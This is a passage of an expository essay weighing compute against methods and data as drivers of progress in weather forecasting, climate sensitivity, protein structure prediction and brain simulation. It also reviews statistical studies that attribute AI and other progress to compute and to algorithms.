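Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Over the same period, computing power grew about tenfold every five years, so each extra day coincided with a hundredfold increase in compute. In the idealised calculation for a chaotic system, that increase would have added about 2.5 days. The comparison is rough, because forecasters did not use all the extra compute for finer grids.

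### Grids, ensembles and observations

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading physics-based weather model. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, report that its grid cells shrank from 210 km across in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. They also report that each halving of cell width takes eight times the computation, so the finer grid needed about 13,000 times as much. If computing power grew tenfold every five years, it rose about 25-million-fold over those 37 years, which leaves a factor of roughly 2,000 for other improvements.

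Weather centres use some of their computing power to run ensembles of about 50 forecasts, each with slightly different starting conditions and physics. If 15 of the 50 predict heavy rain for a city, forecasters can give a probability of about 30%. An ensemble takes about 50 times as much computing as a single forecast on the same grid, and its main benefit is showing users how far to trust the forecast.

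Making better use of observations also takes a lot of compute, but it required a new method as well. A model needs a starting value in every cell, while instruments take measurements at scattered places and times. In 1997, after more than ten years of development, ECMWF introduced a method that adjusts the starting state until a short run of the model agrees with the observations made during that period. By 2015 this took about 100 passes through a 12-hour window. The method made satellite data far more useful, and forecasts for the southern hemisphere, where oceans leave large gaps between weather stations, became almost as good as those for the north.

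Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to separate these contributions. They compared ECMWF's real forecasts with forecasts for the same years from an unchanged system, in which only the observations improved. Better models accounted for most of the reduction in error. Better starting conditions also contributed a lot around 2000, and additional observations contributed less. However, "better models" includes both finer grids and better formulas, so the result does not show how much compute contributed.

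Some forecast errors come from missing observations, which a finer grid cannot supply. In February 2014 a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Bauer and colleagues describe how researchers traced the error to the tropical Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When the researchers reran the forecast and kept that region close to its true state, the error over Europe fell by about half.

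Forecasts can also improve without a finer grid. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports the largest gain in skill in over a decade, after an upgrade in late 2024 that kept the 9 km grid. The ensemble's errors in temperature and wind near the ground fell by 10%.

### Forecasts learned from past weather

Physics-based weather models do not automatically improve as the archive of past weather grows. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, gave this as a reason to learn forecasts from the archive instead. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to ten days. Its training data covered 1979 to 2017.

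GraphCast makes a single forecast that tends towards the average of the possible outcomes, so its maps blur as uncertainty grows. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to generate an ensemble of sharp forecasts. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced FGN, which Google offers as WeatherNext 2. FGN produces different forecasts by randomly varying the network, so it needs only one pass per time step, while a diffusion model needs many.

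| System | Compared with | Result | Time per forecast on one AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (2022) | ECMWF's best single forecast | More accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures | Under 1 minute for 10 days |
| GenCast (2023) | ECMWF's ensemble | More accurate on 97.4% of 1,320 measures | 8 minutes for 15 days |
| FGN (2025) | GenCast | More accurate on most measures | Under 1 minute for 15 days |

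ECMWF's best single forecast took about an hour on a supercomputer. Training the learned models took much less compute than training language models. GraphCast was trained for four weeks on 32 chips, which could have performed at most about 2 × 10²² operations at peak speed, less than a twenty-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4.

Since 2025 ECMWF has issued forecasts from its own learned model, AIFS, alongside those from its physics-based model. ECMWF reports that AIFS has errors 5% to 15% lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead, despite its 31 km grid. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026. The new AIFS also forecasts ocean waves, and Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its errors in wave height are about 10% below those of the physics-based model.

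The advantage did not extend to wind speed ten metres above the ground when *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ensembles, before the May upgrade. The physics-based ensemble was clearly better at every range, and it was still ahead after statistical corrections to both. Hills and coastlines strongly affect wind near the ground, so the coarser grid may be part of the reason.

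Larger networks may further improve learned weather forecasts, but the limited archive of past weather restricts how much. Because there is only one atmosphere to observe, the archive grows by just one year of records each year. Each of FGN's four networks has about three times as many parameters as GenCast, and Alet and colleagues had to halve the weight of one group of variables in training to limit overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely to do well on new cases.

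### Dependence on physics-based models

ERA5, the archive these systems learned from, is also a product of simulation. ECMWF made it by running a physics-based model over past decades and fitting the model to observations, which fills the gaps between instruments with physically plausible values. Learned forecasters also normally start from a state that a physics-based model has helped to estimate. Lam and colleagues therefore described GraphCast as a complement to traditional forecasting, not a replacement.

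ECMWF saw the drawback of this dependence when it upgraded its physics-based model in 2026. The upgrade changed the character of the starting states, and in tests, forecasts from the old version of AIFS had up to 20% more error in temperature near the ground. Clare and colleagues removed nearly all of the added error by training AIFS further on a few months of the new data.

Forecasting directly from observations would end the dependence, and Pinnington's *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (2026) describes ECMWF's work on this. For the moment, combining the two kinds of model looks more promising. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a physics-based forecast that is continually pulled towards the large-scale pattern AIFS predicts. It matched the accuracy of the ordinary physics-based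 forecast with up to 1.5 days more lead time in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours more elsewhere, and it kept finer detail than AIFS.

A learned model can also break physical laws, because ordinary training does not prevent it. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) gives negative rainfall as an example. The update added a final layer that keeps such quantities within physical limits, which is the kind of built-in knowledge that Brooks defended.

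### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is a hard test for models that learn from past weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a location passed the most extreme value in the training data. In these cases, ECMWF's best single forecast beat GraphCast and two other learned models at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew roughly in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts were capped near it.

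Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, objected that the comparison was unfair. A network trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, whereas ECMWF's single forecast is one possible outcome and can be extreme. Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, using heat records from 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN. Just before the July 2022 heatwave reached London, no member of the physics-based ensemble forecast a temperature as high as the one that occurred.

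This objection is strong, but the size of the learned models' lead is uncertain. A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble cut the share of records it missed to between 9% and 16%, although its probabilities for records remained less accurate than those of the learned models. The lead also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contains about 620,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational data about 800,000, but only about 320,000 are in both. Most of the lead disappeared when the forecasts were checked against ERA5. Part of it returned when they were checked against 5,778 weather stations, where the learned ensembles missed about half of the records and the physics-based one missed 62% to 63%. The study also covers only one year and one variable.

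Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did, but underestimated their strongest winds. The ERA5 training data also underestimate these winds, which may partly explain the weakness.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) used the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 to study whether a learned model can forecast events stronger than those in its training data. Around the city, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, while the highest value in the training data for that area was 33 mm. GraphCast forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. But the training data included similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and the tests suggested that GraphCast had learned from those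 storms. The researchers found no evidence that it could extrapolate from weaker ones.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers points to the same conclusion. They removed all strong cyclones from a model's training data, and it could no longer forecast the strongest category. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, it could still forecast them there. The record-breaking events that matter most for learned models may therefore be those without precedent anywhere, and the physical equations remain the safer guide for these.

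### Why estimates of climate sensitivity hardly narrowed

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013. Climate modellers' computing power grew several million-fold over those 34 years, if it kept pace with weather forecasters'.

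A doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2 °C of warming if nothing else changed. But warming alters water vapour, ice and clouds, which add to the warming or reduce it. If these feedbacks together return a fraction f of any warming as further warming, the total is:

warming = 1.2 °C / (1 − f)

With the feedback factor f at 0.6 the result is 3 °C, and with f at 0.7 it is 4 °C. A small error in the feedbacks therefore produces a large error in the answer, and clouds are the most uncertain feedback. Low clouds over the oceans cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and how many of them survive in a warmer world depends on air movements far smaller than the grid cells of a climate model. Each halving of cell width takes eight times the compute, so shrinking the cells from 100 km to 100 m would take about a billion times as much. If compute kept growing tenfold every five years, that increase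 would take 45 years. Even then, the model would need a formula, checked against measurements, for how droplets form on specks of dust and salt.

Modellers also cannot test these predictions the way weather forecasters test theirs. Forecasters learn every day how their last forecast turned out, and they can discard a change that made forecasts worse. To do the same, modellers would have to wait for carbon dioxide to double several times and compare the results.

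In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to between 2.5 and 4 °C, mainly by combining studies of cloud processes with the warming observed so far and evidence from ancient climates. The newest climate models alone gave a wider range than the previous generation, 1.8 to 5.6 °C compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C.

### Folding proteins step by step

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Thompson and colleagues cite an early estimate that a medium-sized protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, so a computer cannot try them all. Molecular dynamics instead simulates the folding by computing the forces on every atom, moving each atom slightly, and repeating.

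Protein folding is difficult to simulate because it takes so many steps. Each step covers about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), because atoms vibrate so quickly that longer steps give wrong results. A millisecond of folding therefore takes 400 billion steps, which must run one after another however many processors share the work.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, designed a supercomputer called Anton solely to speed up the steps of molecular dynamics simulations. From 2008 it could simulate about 17 microseconds of a small protein's motion in water per day, compared with a few tenths of a microsecond on general-purpose machines. In 2010 the laboratory published a simulation of a full millisecond, about 100 times longer than any before it. A year later it published simulations of 12 small proteins folding by themselves into shapes close to the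 measured ones.

For these proteins, the old formulation was sound and needed only faster computation. But they have at most 80 amino acids and fold unusually fast. Many proteins take a second or more to fold. Simulating one second would have taken the first Anton 160 years, and its successor, which is about five times faster, would need more than 30.

Faster simulations also exposed a problem with the approximate formulas that molecular dynamics uses to estimate forces. In 2012, researchers at the same laboratory tested whether long runs could improve rough predictions of protein structures. In most cases, the simulated protein drifted further from its true shape. They concluded that the main obstacle was the accuracy of the formulas, which a faster machine would not have improved.

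### What AlphaFold 2 used instead

In CASP, a contest held every two years, researchers predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match and scores around 90 are comparable with laboratory measurements. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a median score just under 60 on the hardest targets, which resemble no known structure. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached 87 on those targets and 92.4 overall.

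AlphaFold 2 does not simulate folding. It relies on evolutionary data, known structures and a new network architecture:

- **Related sequences.** The program collects versions of the protein from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Pairs that change together are therefore clues to the shape.
- **Known structures.** Its training used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. It can also use a similar known structure as a template.
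- **A new architecture.** One part of the network keeps a table of relations between every pair of amino acids and repeatedly checks it for consistency. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. Another part turns the table into positions in space, and the network then runs several more times on its own output.

Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores of Google's AI chips, or at most about 8 × 10²¹ operations. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, could have done this in about three months. It could not also have run the many failed experiments that come before a successful design, and the Protein Data Bank was then about a third of its later size. Still, the finished method needed far less compute than one would expect from how late it arrived.

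Nobody can say how much AlphaFold's rivals would have gained from more compute. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from CASP and could work out the compute for only five systems, two of which were versions of AlphaFold.

### Did AlphaFold solve the problem or replace it?

Biologists had used "the protein folding problem" for at least two questions: what shape a given chain will take, and how it gets there. With AlphaFold 2, researchers could answer the first question for most single proteins. In 2022 DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

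AlphaFold 2 is less accurate when the databases contain fewer than about 30 related sequences, although a protein's folding in the cell does not depend on those sequences. It is also poor at predicting how a single mutation changes a structure. It usually gives one shape for each protein, but some proteins have no fixed shape and others switch between several.

AlphaFold 2 did not explain how proteins fold. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral and colleagues at Oxford took the intermediate shapes that it and similar programs produce on the way to a final structure and compared them with laboratory data on folding. The programs were worse at predicting the type of folding pathway than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length, and their results did not correlate with folding speed.

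AlphaFold replaced the hard calculation of how a protein folds with an easier prediction of its final shape, which was what most users wanted. A drug designer who needs the shape of a target has little need to know how it folded, but the folding process matters a great deal to researchers who study diseases in which proteins misfold.

Later work has brought simulation back as a source of training data. BioEmu, a model Microsoft published in 2025, generates the range of shapes a protein moves between. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, so step-by-step simulation provided training data for BioEmu, as physics-based models do for learned weather forecasts. BioEmu samples thousands of shapes an hour on one graphics processor, but it does not show the order or speed of the movements.

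### A worm with 302 neurons

The hermaphrodite of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues in Cambridge published a map of nearly all of the neurons' roughly 7,000 connections, which they had traced by hand through thousands of electron microscope pictures. A simulation that updated each connection 10,000 times a second, with 100 operations per update, would need 7 billion operations a second. That is about a ten-thousandth of the peak speed of the graphics card that roughly met Moravec's forecast for the human brain.

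Computers have been powerful enough for decades, but nobody has been able to predict the behaviour of the worm C. elegans from the wiring diagram of its nervous system. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed simulation of the worm's body. In the project's best-known demonstration, the simulated body crawls, but only because programmers supplied the rhythm of the muscles.

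A wiring diagram leaves out most of what a simulation needs. Electron microscope pictures show where two neurons meet, but not how strongly one affects the other, or even whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. In most of the worm's neurons, voltage rises and falls gradually rather than in all-or-nothing pulses. These changes depend on each cell's mix of ion channels, and researchers have recorded them properly in only some of the neurons. Neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift to other cells and affect them without any visible connection.

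In 2023 a group at Princeton under Andrew Leifer stimulated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, and signals that travel outside the wired connections explained part of the difference.

Guessing the missing values by brute force is hopeless. The worm has about 2,000 pairs of neurons joined by chemical connections. Even if the only unknown were whether each pair's connection excites or inhibits, there would be 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², possibilities. The chemical a neuron releases narrows the possibilities, but the effect also depends on the receiving cell.

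Compute is more useful when there are recordings to fit. In 2024 researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a model of 136 of the worm's neurons in a simulated body. They adjusted the connection strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms, and the simulated worm then zigzagged towards food as real ones do. But many sets of strengths could fit the same recordings, so the result does not show that the model works as the worm does.

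### What the fly's wiring diagram made possible

In October 2024 the international project FlyWire published a map of the connections in an entire adult fruit-fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The map proved more useful for simulation than the worm's example had suggested.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a very simple model that runs on a laptop. Every neuron followed the same rule, firing when it received enough input, and the strength of a connection depended only on the number of synapses. They inferred whether a connection excites or inhibits from the chemical the neuron releases, which software can often identify from the microscope pictures. When they activated the sugar-tasting neurons in the model, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding.

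A group under Janne Lappalainen and Srinivas Turaga went further with a model of part of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from the map, left the properties of the cells unknown, and trained the model to detect movement in videos. The trained model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the training had used none of those measurements. Here compute did supply the missing parameters, because the researchers knew the wiring and could guess what the circuit was for.

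Wiring alone will not always be enough to predict how neurons behave. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed with artificial networks that two networks can have identical wiring and perform the same task while their neurons behave quite differently. Recordings from a modest share of the neurons removed much of the ambiguity. The test for the fly models was also easier than the one for the worm models, because it involved predicting the responses of particular circuits rather than the behaviour of a whole animal. Most neurons in the fly's brain also fire pulses, which are easier to model with a simple rule than the worm's gradual voltage changes.

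### The attempts at a human brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer, and said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 the project published its main result, a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Nobody had mapped the connections in that tissue, so the team measured a sample of cells and filled in the rest with general rules. The simulated tissue reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue, but it did not perform any of the tasks a rat's brain performs. The project ended in 2024.

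The Human Brain Project, which Markram also helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, most of it from the European Union. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest, many because they thought a large simulation was premature. New leaders then turned the project towards brain atlases, shared data and computing services. It produced useful tools and maps, but no simulation of a human brain.

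The number of neurons did not stop these projects. As early as 2013, Japan's K computer simulated a network of 1.7 billion simplified neurons, taking 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. The connections were random, so the simulation tested the computer but provided no evidence about how a brain works. In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese colleagues used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons modelled in more detail. They still had to set many of the connections using averages and general rules, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses.

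It is unclear how much computing power simulating a human brain would take. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁸ operations a second if simple models of firing neurons are enough, and 10²² if the simulation must follow voltages within each cell. Biologists would have to determine which figure applies, since more computing power would not settle it.

Measurements are improving, though from a small base. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses, together with recordings of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. The worm models long lacked this combination of wiring and recordings from the same tissue. But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain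 emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in neighbouring fields. With so few people making the measurements, cheaper chips are unlikely to determine how fast the field advances.

### Equations, records and missing measurements

| Problem | Are the equations known? | Records to learn from | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather up to ten days ahead | Yes, except for small-scale processes | Decades of global weather | Compute at first, then also methods and observations |
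| Climate sensitivity | Not well enough for clouds | None of a doubling measured with modern instruments | Small-scale cloud processes and a lack of tests |
| Shape of a protein | Approximately | About 170,000 structures and far more sequences | A method that could use the records |
| Folding and motion of a protein | Approximately | Few | Number of steps and accuracy of the force formulas |
| Behaviour of the worm | Only in general form | Wiring, with few recordings until recently | Measurements of the neurons |

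Weather forecasting is the best evidence for the view that some problems can't be solved until the hardware is good enough. The method existed half a century before any machine could run it, and forecasts have improved with nearly every faster machine since. Even so, forecasters had to keep inventing ways to represent clouds and use satellite data, and the most recent large improvement came without a finer grid.

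The learned shortcuts worked on problems for which people had already spent decades collecting data. GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 both depended on large public archives that others had built for different purposes, and both took little compute compared with language models. Their success is weak evidence that a similar network could predict climate sensitivity, because training it the same way would require observations of many planets with doubled carbon dioxide. A network can learn from climate simulations instead, but it then reproduces their errors about clouds.

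A thousand times more compute would have done almost nothing to improve models of the worm's nervous system in 1990 or 2010, because there was too little data to fit. It would help more now. Leifer's recordings and the trained models of the fly's visual system suggest that fitting can fill in many unknown values once the wiring is known and enough activity has been recorded. A larger computer can also test more candidate models against the same recordings.

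## Statistical studies of compute and past progress

Case histories cannot show how much progress came from compute and how much from new methods, so several groups have used statistics. They recorded how much compute each of many systems used and how well it performed, then fitted a curve. Performance rose with compute in every field they examined. But better methods usually accompanied the extra compute, so compute's own contribution is very hard to measure.

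### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

In 2022 Thompson and colleagues studied five fields. For each, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so the slope is the performance gain associated with ten times the compute. The chess programs date from 1957 to 2019, and the Go programs from 1990 onwards. The weather forecasts come from the US agency NOAA, and the drilling records from BP's exploratory offshore wells.

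| Field | Data points | Gain with 10× compute | Variation explained | Gain when only changes are compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | Error 0.33 °F lower | 94% | 0.21 °F |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 |
| Drilling success | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 |

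The "variation explained" is the share of the differences in performance that the fitted line accounts for. It ranged from 49% for Go to 94% for three-day forecasts. Thompson and colleagues concluded that in most of these fields, computing power mattered at least as much as everything else combined.

The drilling result is shaky. Thompson and colleagues dropped three of the four oil companies they had meant to include because the data were sparse or implausible, leaving only BP. They also had to estimate how quickly drilling gets harder for BP as the easy sites run out, and put it at 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew about 70% a year, which corresponds to a gain of about 10 points a year if each tenfold increase adds 43 points. The two estimated effects nearly cancel, so an error in one could easily hide an error in the other.

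### Why steady gains took exponential growth in compute

In these fits, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor. A chess program that goes from a thousand positions a second to ten thousand gains about as much as one that goes from a million to ten million. Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that is 34 points a year, close to the 38 points a year that programs actually gained. Chess follows this pattern because searching each further move ahead multiplies the work. In weather forecasting, chaos has a similar effect.

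Economists usually expect output to be proportional to a power of each input. Thompson and colleagues also fitted that form and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11 for compute. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute raises performance by only 12%. For comparison, they cite exponents of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output.

The exponents for chess and Go mean little, however, because only differences in rating matter. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the exponents without changing the result of any game. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80%, four times the opponent's share. Measured by that ratio of scores, performance grows roughly as the 0.6 power of compute, a far better return than an exponent of 0.05.

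### Five protein predictors

The protein result shows most clearly how such a regression can fail to separate the effect of compute from that of design. It rests on only five systems, and Thompson and colleagues had to guess the first AlphaFold's compute as four times that of another program, ProSPr. The best of the five, AlphaFold 2, used a lot of compute but also had a new design. No system in the sample combined AlphaFold 2's compute with an older design, or its design with much less compute, so the fitted line would look the same even if the new design accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

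Thompson and colleagues also report a test in which the method stayed the same. The group behind Rosetta@home, which predicts protein structures on volunteers' computers, generated more candidate structures for each protein. According to the text, ten times the compute improved scores by 3% on the hardest targets and by up to 8% on easier ones. But the accompanying table gives gains of 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, a tenth as large.

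If the table is right, the gain on hard targets was 0.3 points out of 100, less than a twentieth of the 6.7 points in the main regression. If the text is right instead, and means percentage points, the gain was still less than half of the 6.7 points. Generating more candidates is only one use of compute, and training a larger network might have helped more. Still, the test is good evidence that much of the 6.7 points came from changes in method.

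### When compute and methods rise together

Statisticians call this problem confounding. If two possible causes change together, we cannot tell from the data how much each contributed. For NOAA, the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. Anything else that improved steadily, such as satellites or the formulas for clouds, would therefore fit the fall in forecast errors almost as well as computing power does.

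A new method may also lead people to use more compute. In 2006 Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it. The method worked well on many processors at once, and in 2008 the creators of the program MoGo ran it on a supercomputer. Spending on Go hardware jumped because programmers had a method that could use it. In a regression on computing power, the gain from the new method is counted as a gain from compute.

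The chess regression leaves 12% of the variation to factors other than compute, such as better algorithms. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed special hardware that examined 200 million positions a second. Better methods must therefore have contributed far more than the 12% suggests, and most of their contribution is counted in the share attributed to compute.

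Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation mainly with evidence from outside the regressions. Engineers in these fields run experiments before they buy computers. NOAA, for example, can run a forecast for two hours instead of the required one, check whether it improves, and use the result to justify buying a faster machine. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, which they would be unlikely to do if the extra power did not improve their results.

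These are good reasons to believe that compute improves forecasts, but they do not show that the slopes are the right size. Thompson and colleagues themselves say that NOAA's tests help it obtain enough computing power to run a *new* method on time. Buyers may likewise have paid for faster machines because better programs had made the machines worth buying.

Thompson and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only the changes from one data point to the next, which removes a shared upward trend (last column of the table). The effect held up well in Go and for three-day forecasts. In chess it fell by more than half, explained only 3% of the variation and was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It was also not significant for forecasts four to seven days ahead. They point out that this test is strict, because programmers may need time to make good use of a new machine.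 In their conclusion, they credit half or more of the improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is a much weaker claim than crediting computing power alone.

For some older problems, researchers can separate the effects of better hardware and better algorithms by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes such a comparison for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Over about 20 years, hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms became about 9 times faster, or 50 times for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Another group tested programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, and found that new programs on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems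 as old programs on 2019 hardware.

### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of published image classifiers and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, 79.1% by the ImageNet contest's measure. EfficientNet, a network from 2019, needed a forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute because it took 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as much arithmetic per pass. From 2012 to 2019, the compute required halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

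The 44-fold saving depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping it there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. Changing how quickly the newer networks adjusted their parameters often altered their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

More seriously, the method leaves out the ideas that first make a new level of performance possible. No earlier program could match AlexNet, so the 44-fold reduction in compute doesn't include the contribution of the ideas behind AlexNet itself. Hernandez and Brown thought an earlier game-playing network could easily have needed at least 1,000 times more compute to reach AlphaGo's level, so they expected their method to underestimate the contribution of new ideas. The method also can't show how much of the progress since AlexNet came from compute, because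 it measures only how much less compute is now needed to match AlexNet's performance.

### Dividing the credit in image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to separate the contributions of compute, data and algorithms using published results for about a hundred image classifiers. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, the number of training images and its year of publication. The year stands in for algorithms, so if a later model did better than an earlier one with the same compute and data, they counted the difference as algorithmic progress.

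In this formula, the benefit of compute depends on how good the algorithms are, so the credit each gets depends on which one improves first. Suppose better algorithms alone would raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, more compute alone would raise it to 65%, and both together would raise it to 70%. If the algorithms improve first, each contributes 10 points. If compute grows first, it contributes 15 points and the algorithms only 5. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. In the example, compute would get 12.5 of the 20 points, or 62.5%.

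The average is fair in a mathematical sense, but it can hide how progress happened. When a new method makes extra compute useful for the first time, neither would have helped without the other. The average gives each exactly half the credit, but no percentage describes such a case well.

By this measure, algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 network with shortcut connections, and compute for 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger and later Transformer, algorithms accounted for 42%, compute for 44% and additional data for 15%. Algorithms mattered more than compute in the early years but less in the later ones. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu judged algorithms and compute about equally important. They estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

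They got a faster rate than Hernandez and Brown partly because they did not fix the target at AlexNet's accuracy. At fixed targets, they estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy but less than three weeks for 88%. An old method can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, but it may never reach a hard one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that a fitted formula in effect averages over the targets. However, fitting the formula requires more data than researchers usually have, and it assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

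### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same approach to 231 models, scored by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection of news articles. It starts from a scaling law with one term for the number of parameters, N, and one for the number of training tokens, D:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

The formula treats better algorithms as growth in the *effective* values of N (parameters) and D (training data). For example, if a model does as well as an older one with twice its parameters, its effective N is twice its real N. Effective compute grows by the growth in effective N multiplied by the growth in effective D. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, the researchers estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3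 months.

If that pace held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. Its share was larger, between 60% and 95%, when calculated using Shapley values for pairs of models.

The 22,000-fold saving comes from extending a trend. Nobody has observed a saving that large, and no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold one. The trend may not hold for small models, since some recent methods help little or not at all at small scale. The figure also includes the effect of better training text, which the formula cannot separate from better algorithms.

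The Transformer alone was equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in compute, with a wide interval from 3 to 46. That would be about a fifth of all algorithmic progress over the nine years. The researchers acknowledge that this could be an underestimate if the Transformer also made it possible to use much more compute productively, because part of the million-fold increase in compute would then have achieved little without the new design. They also list as a limitation that new algorithms and larger models appeared at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

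### Leading models and the rest

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) asked whether leading developers are ahead because of compute or private techniques. They analysed the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They used a regression to estimate the effects of compute, release period and developer. The period effect captures methods shared by all developers, and the developer effect captures private techniques, the "secret sauce". They attributed the remaining variation to individual models.

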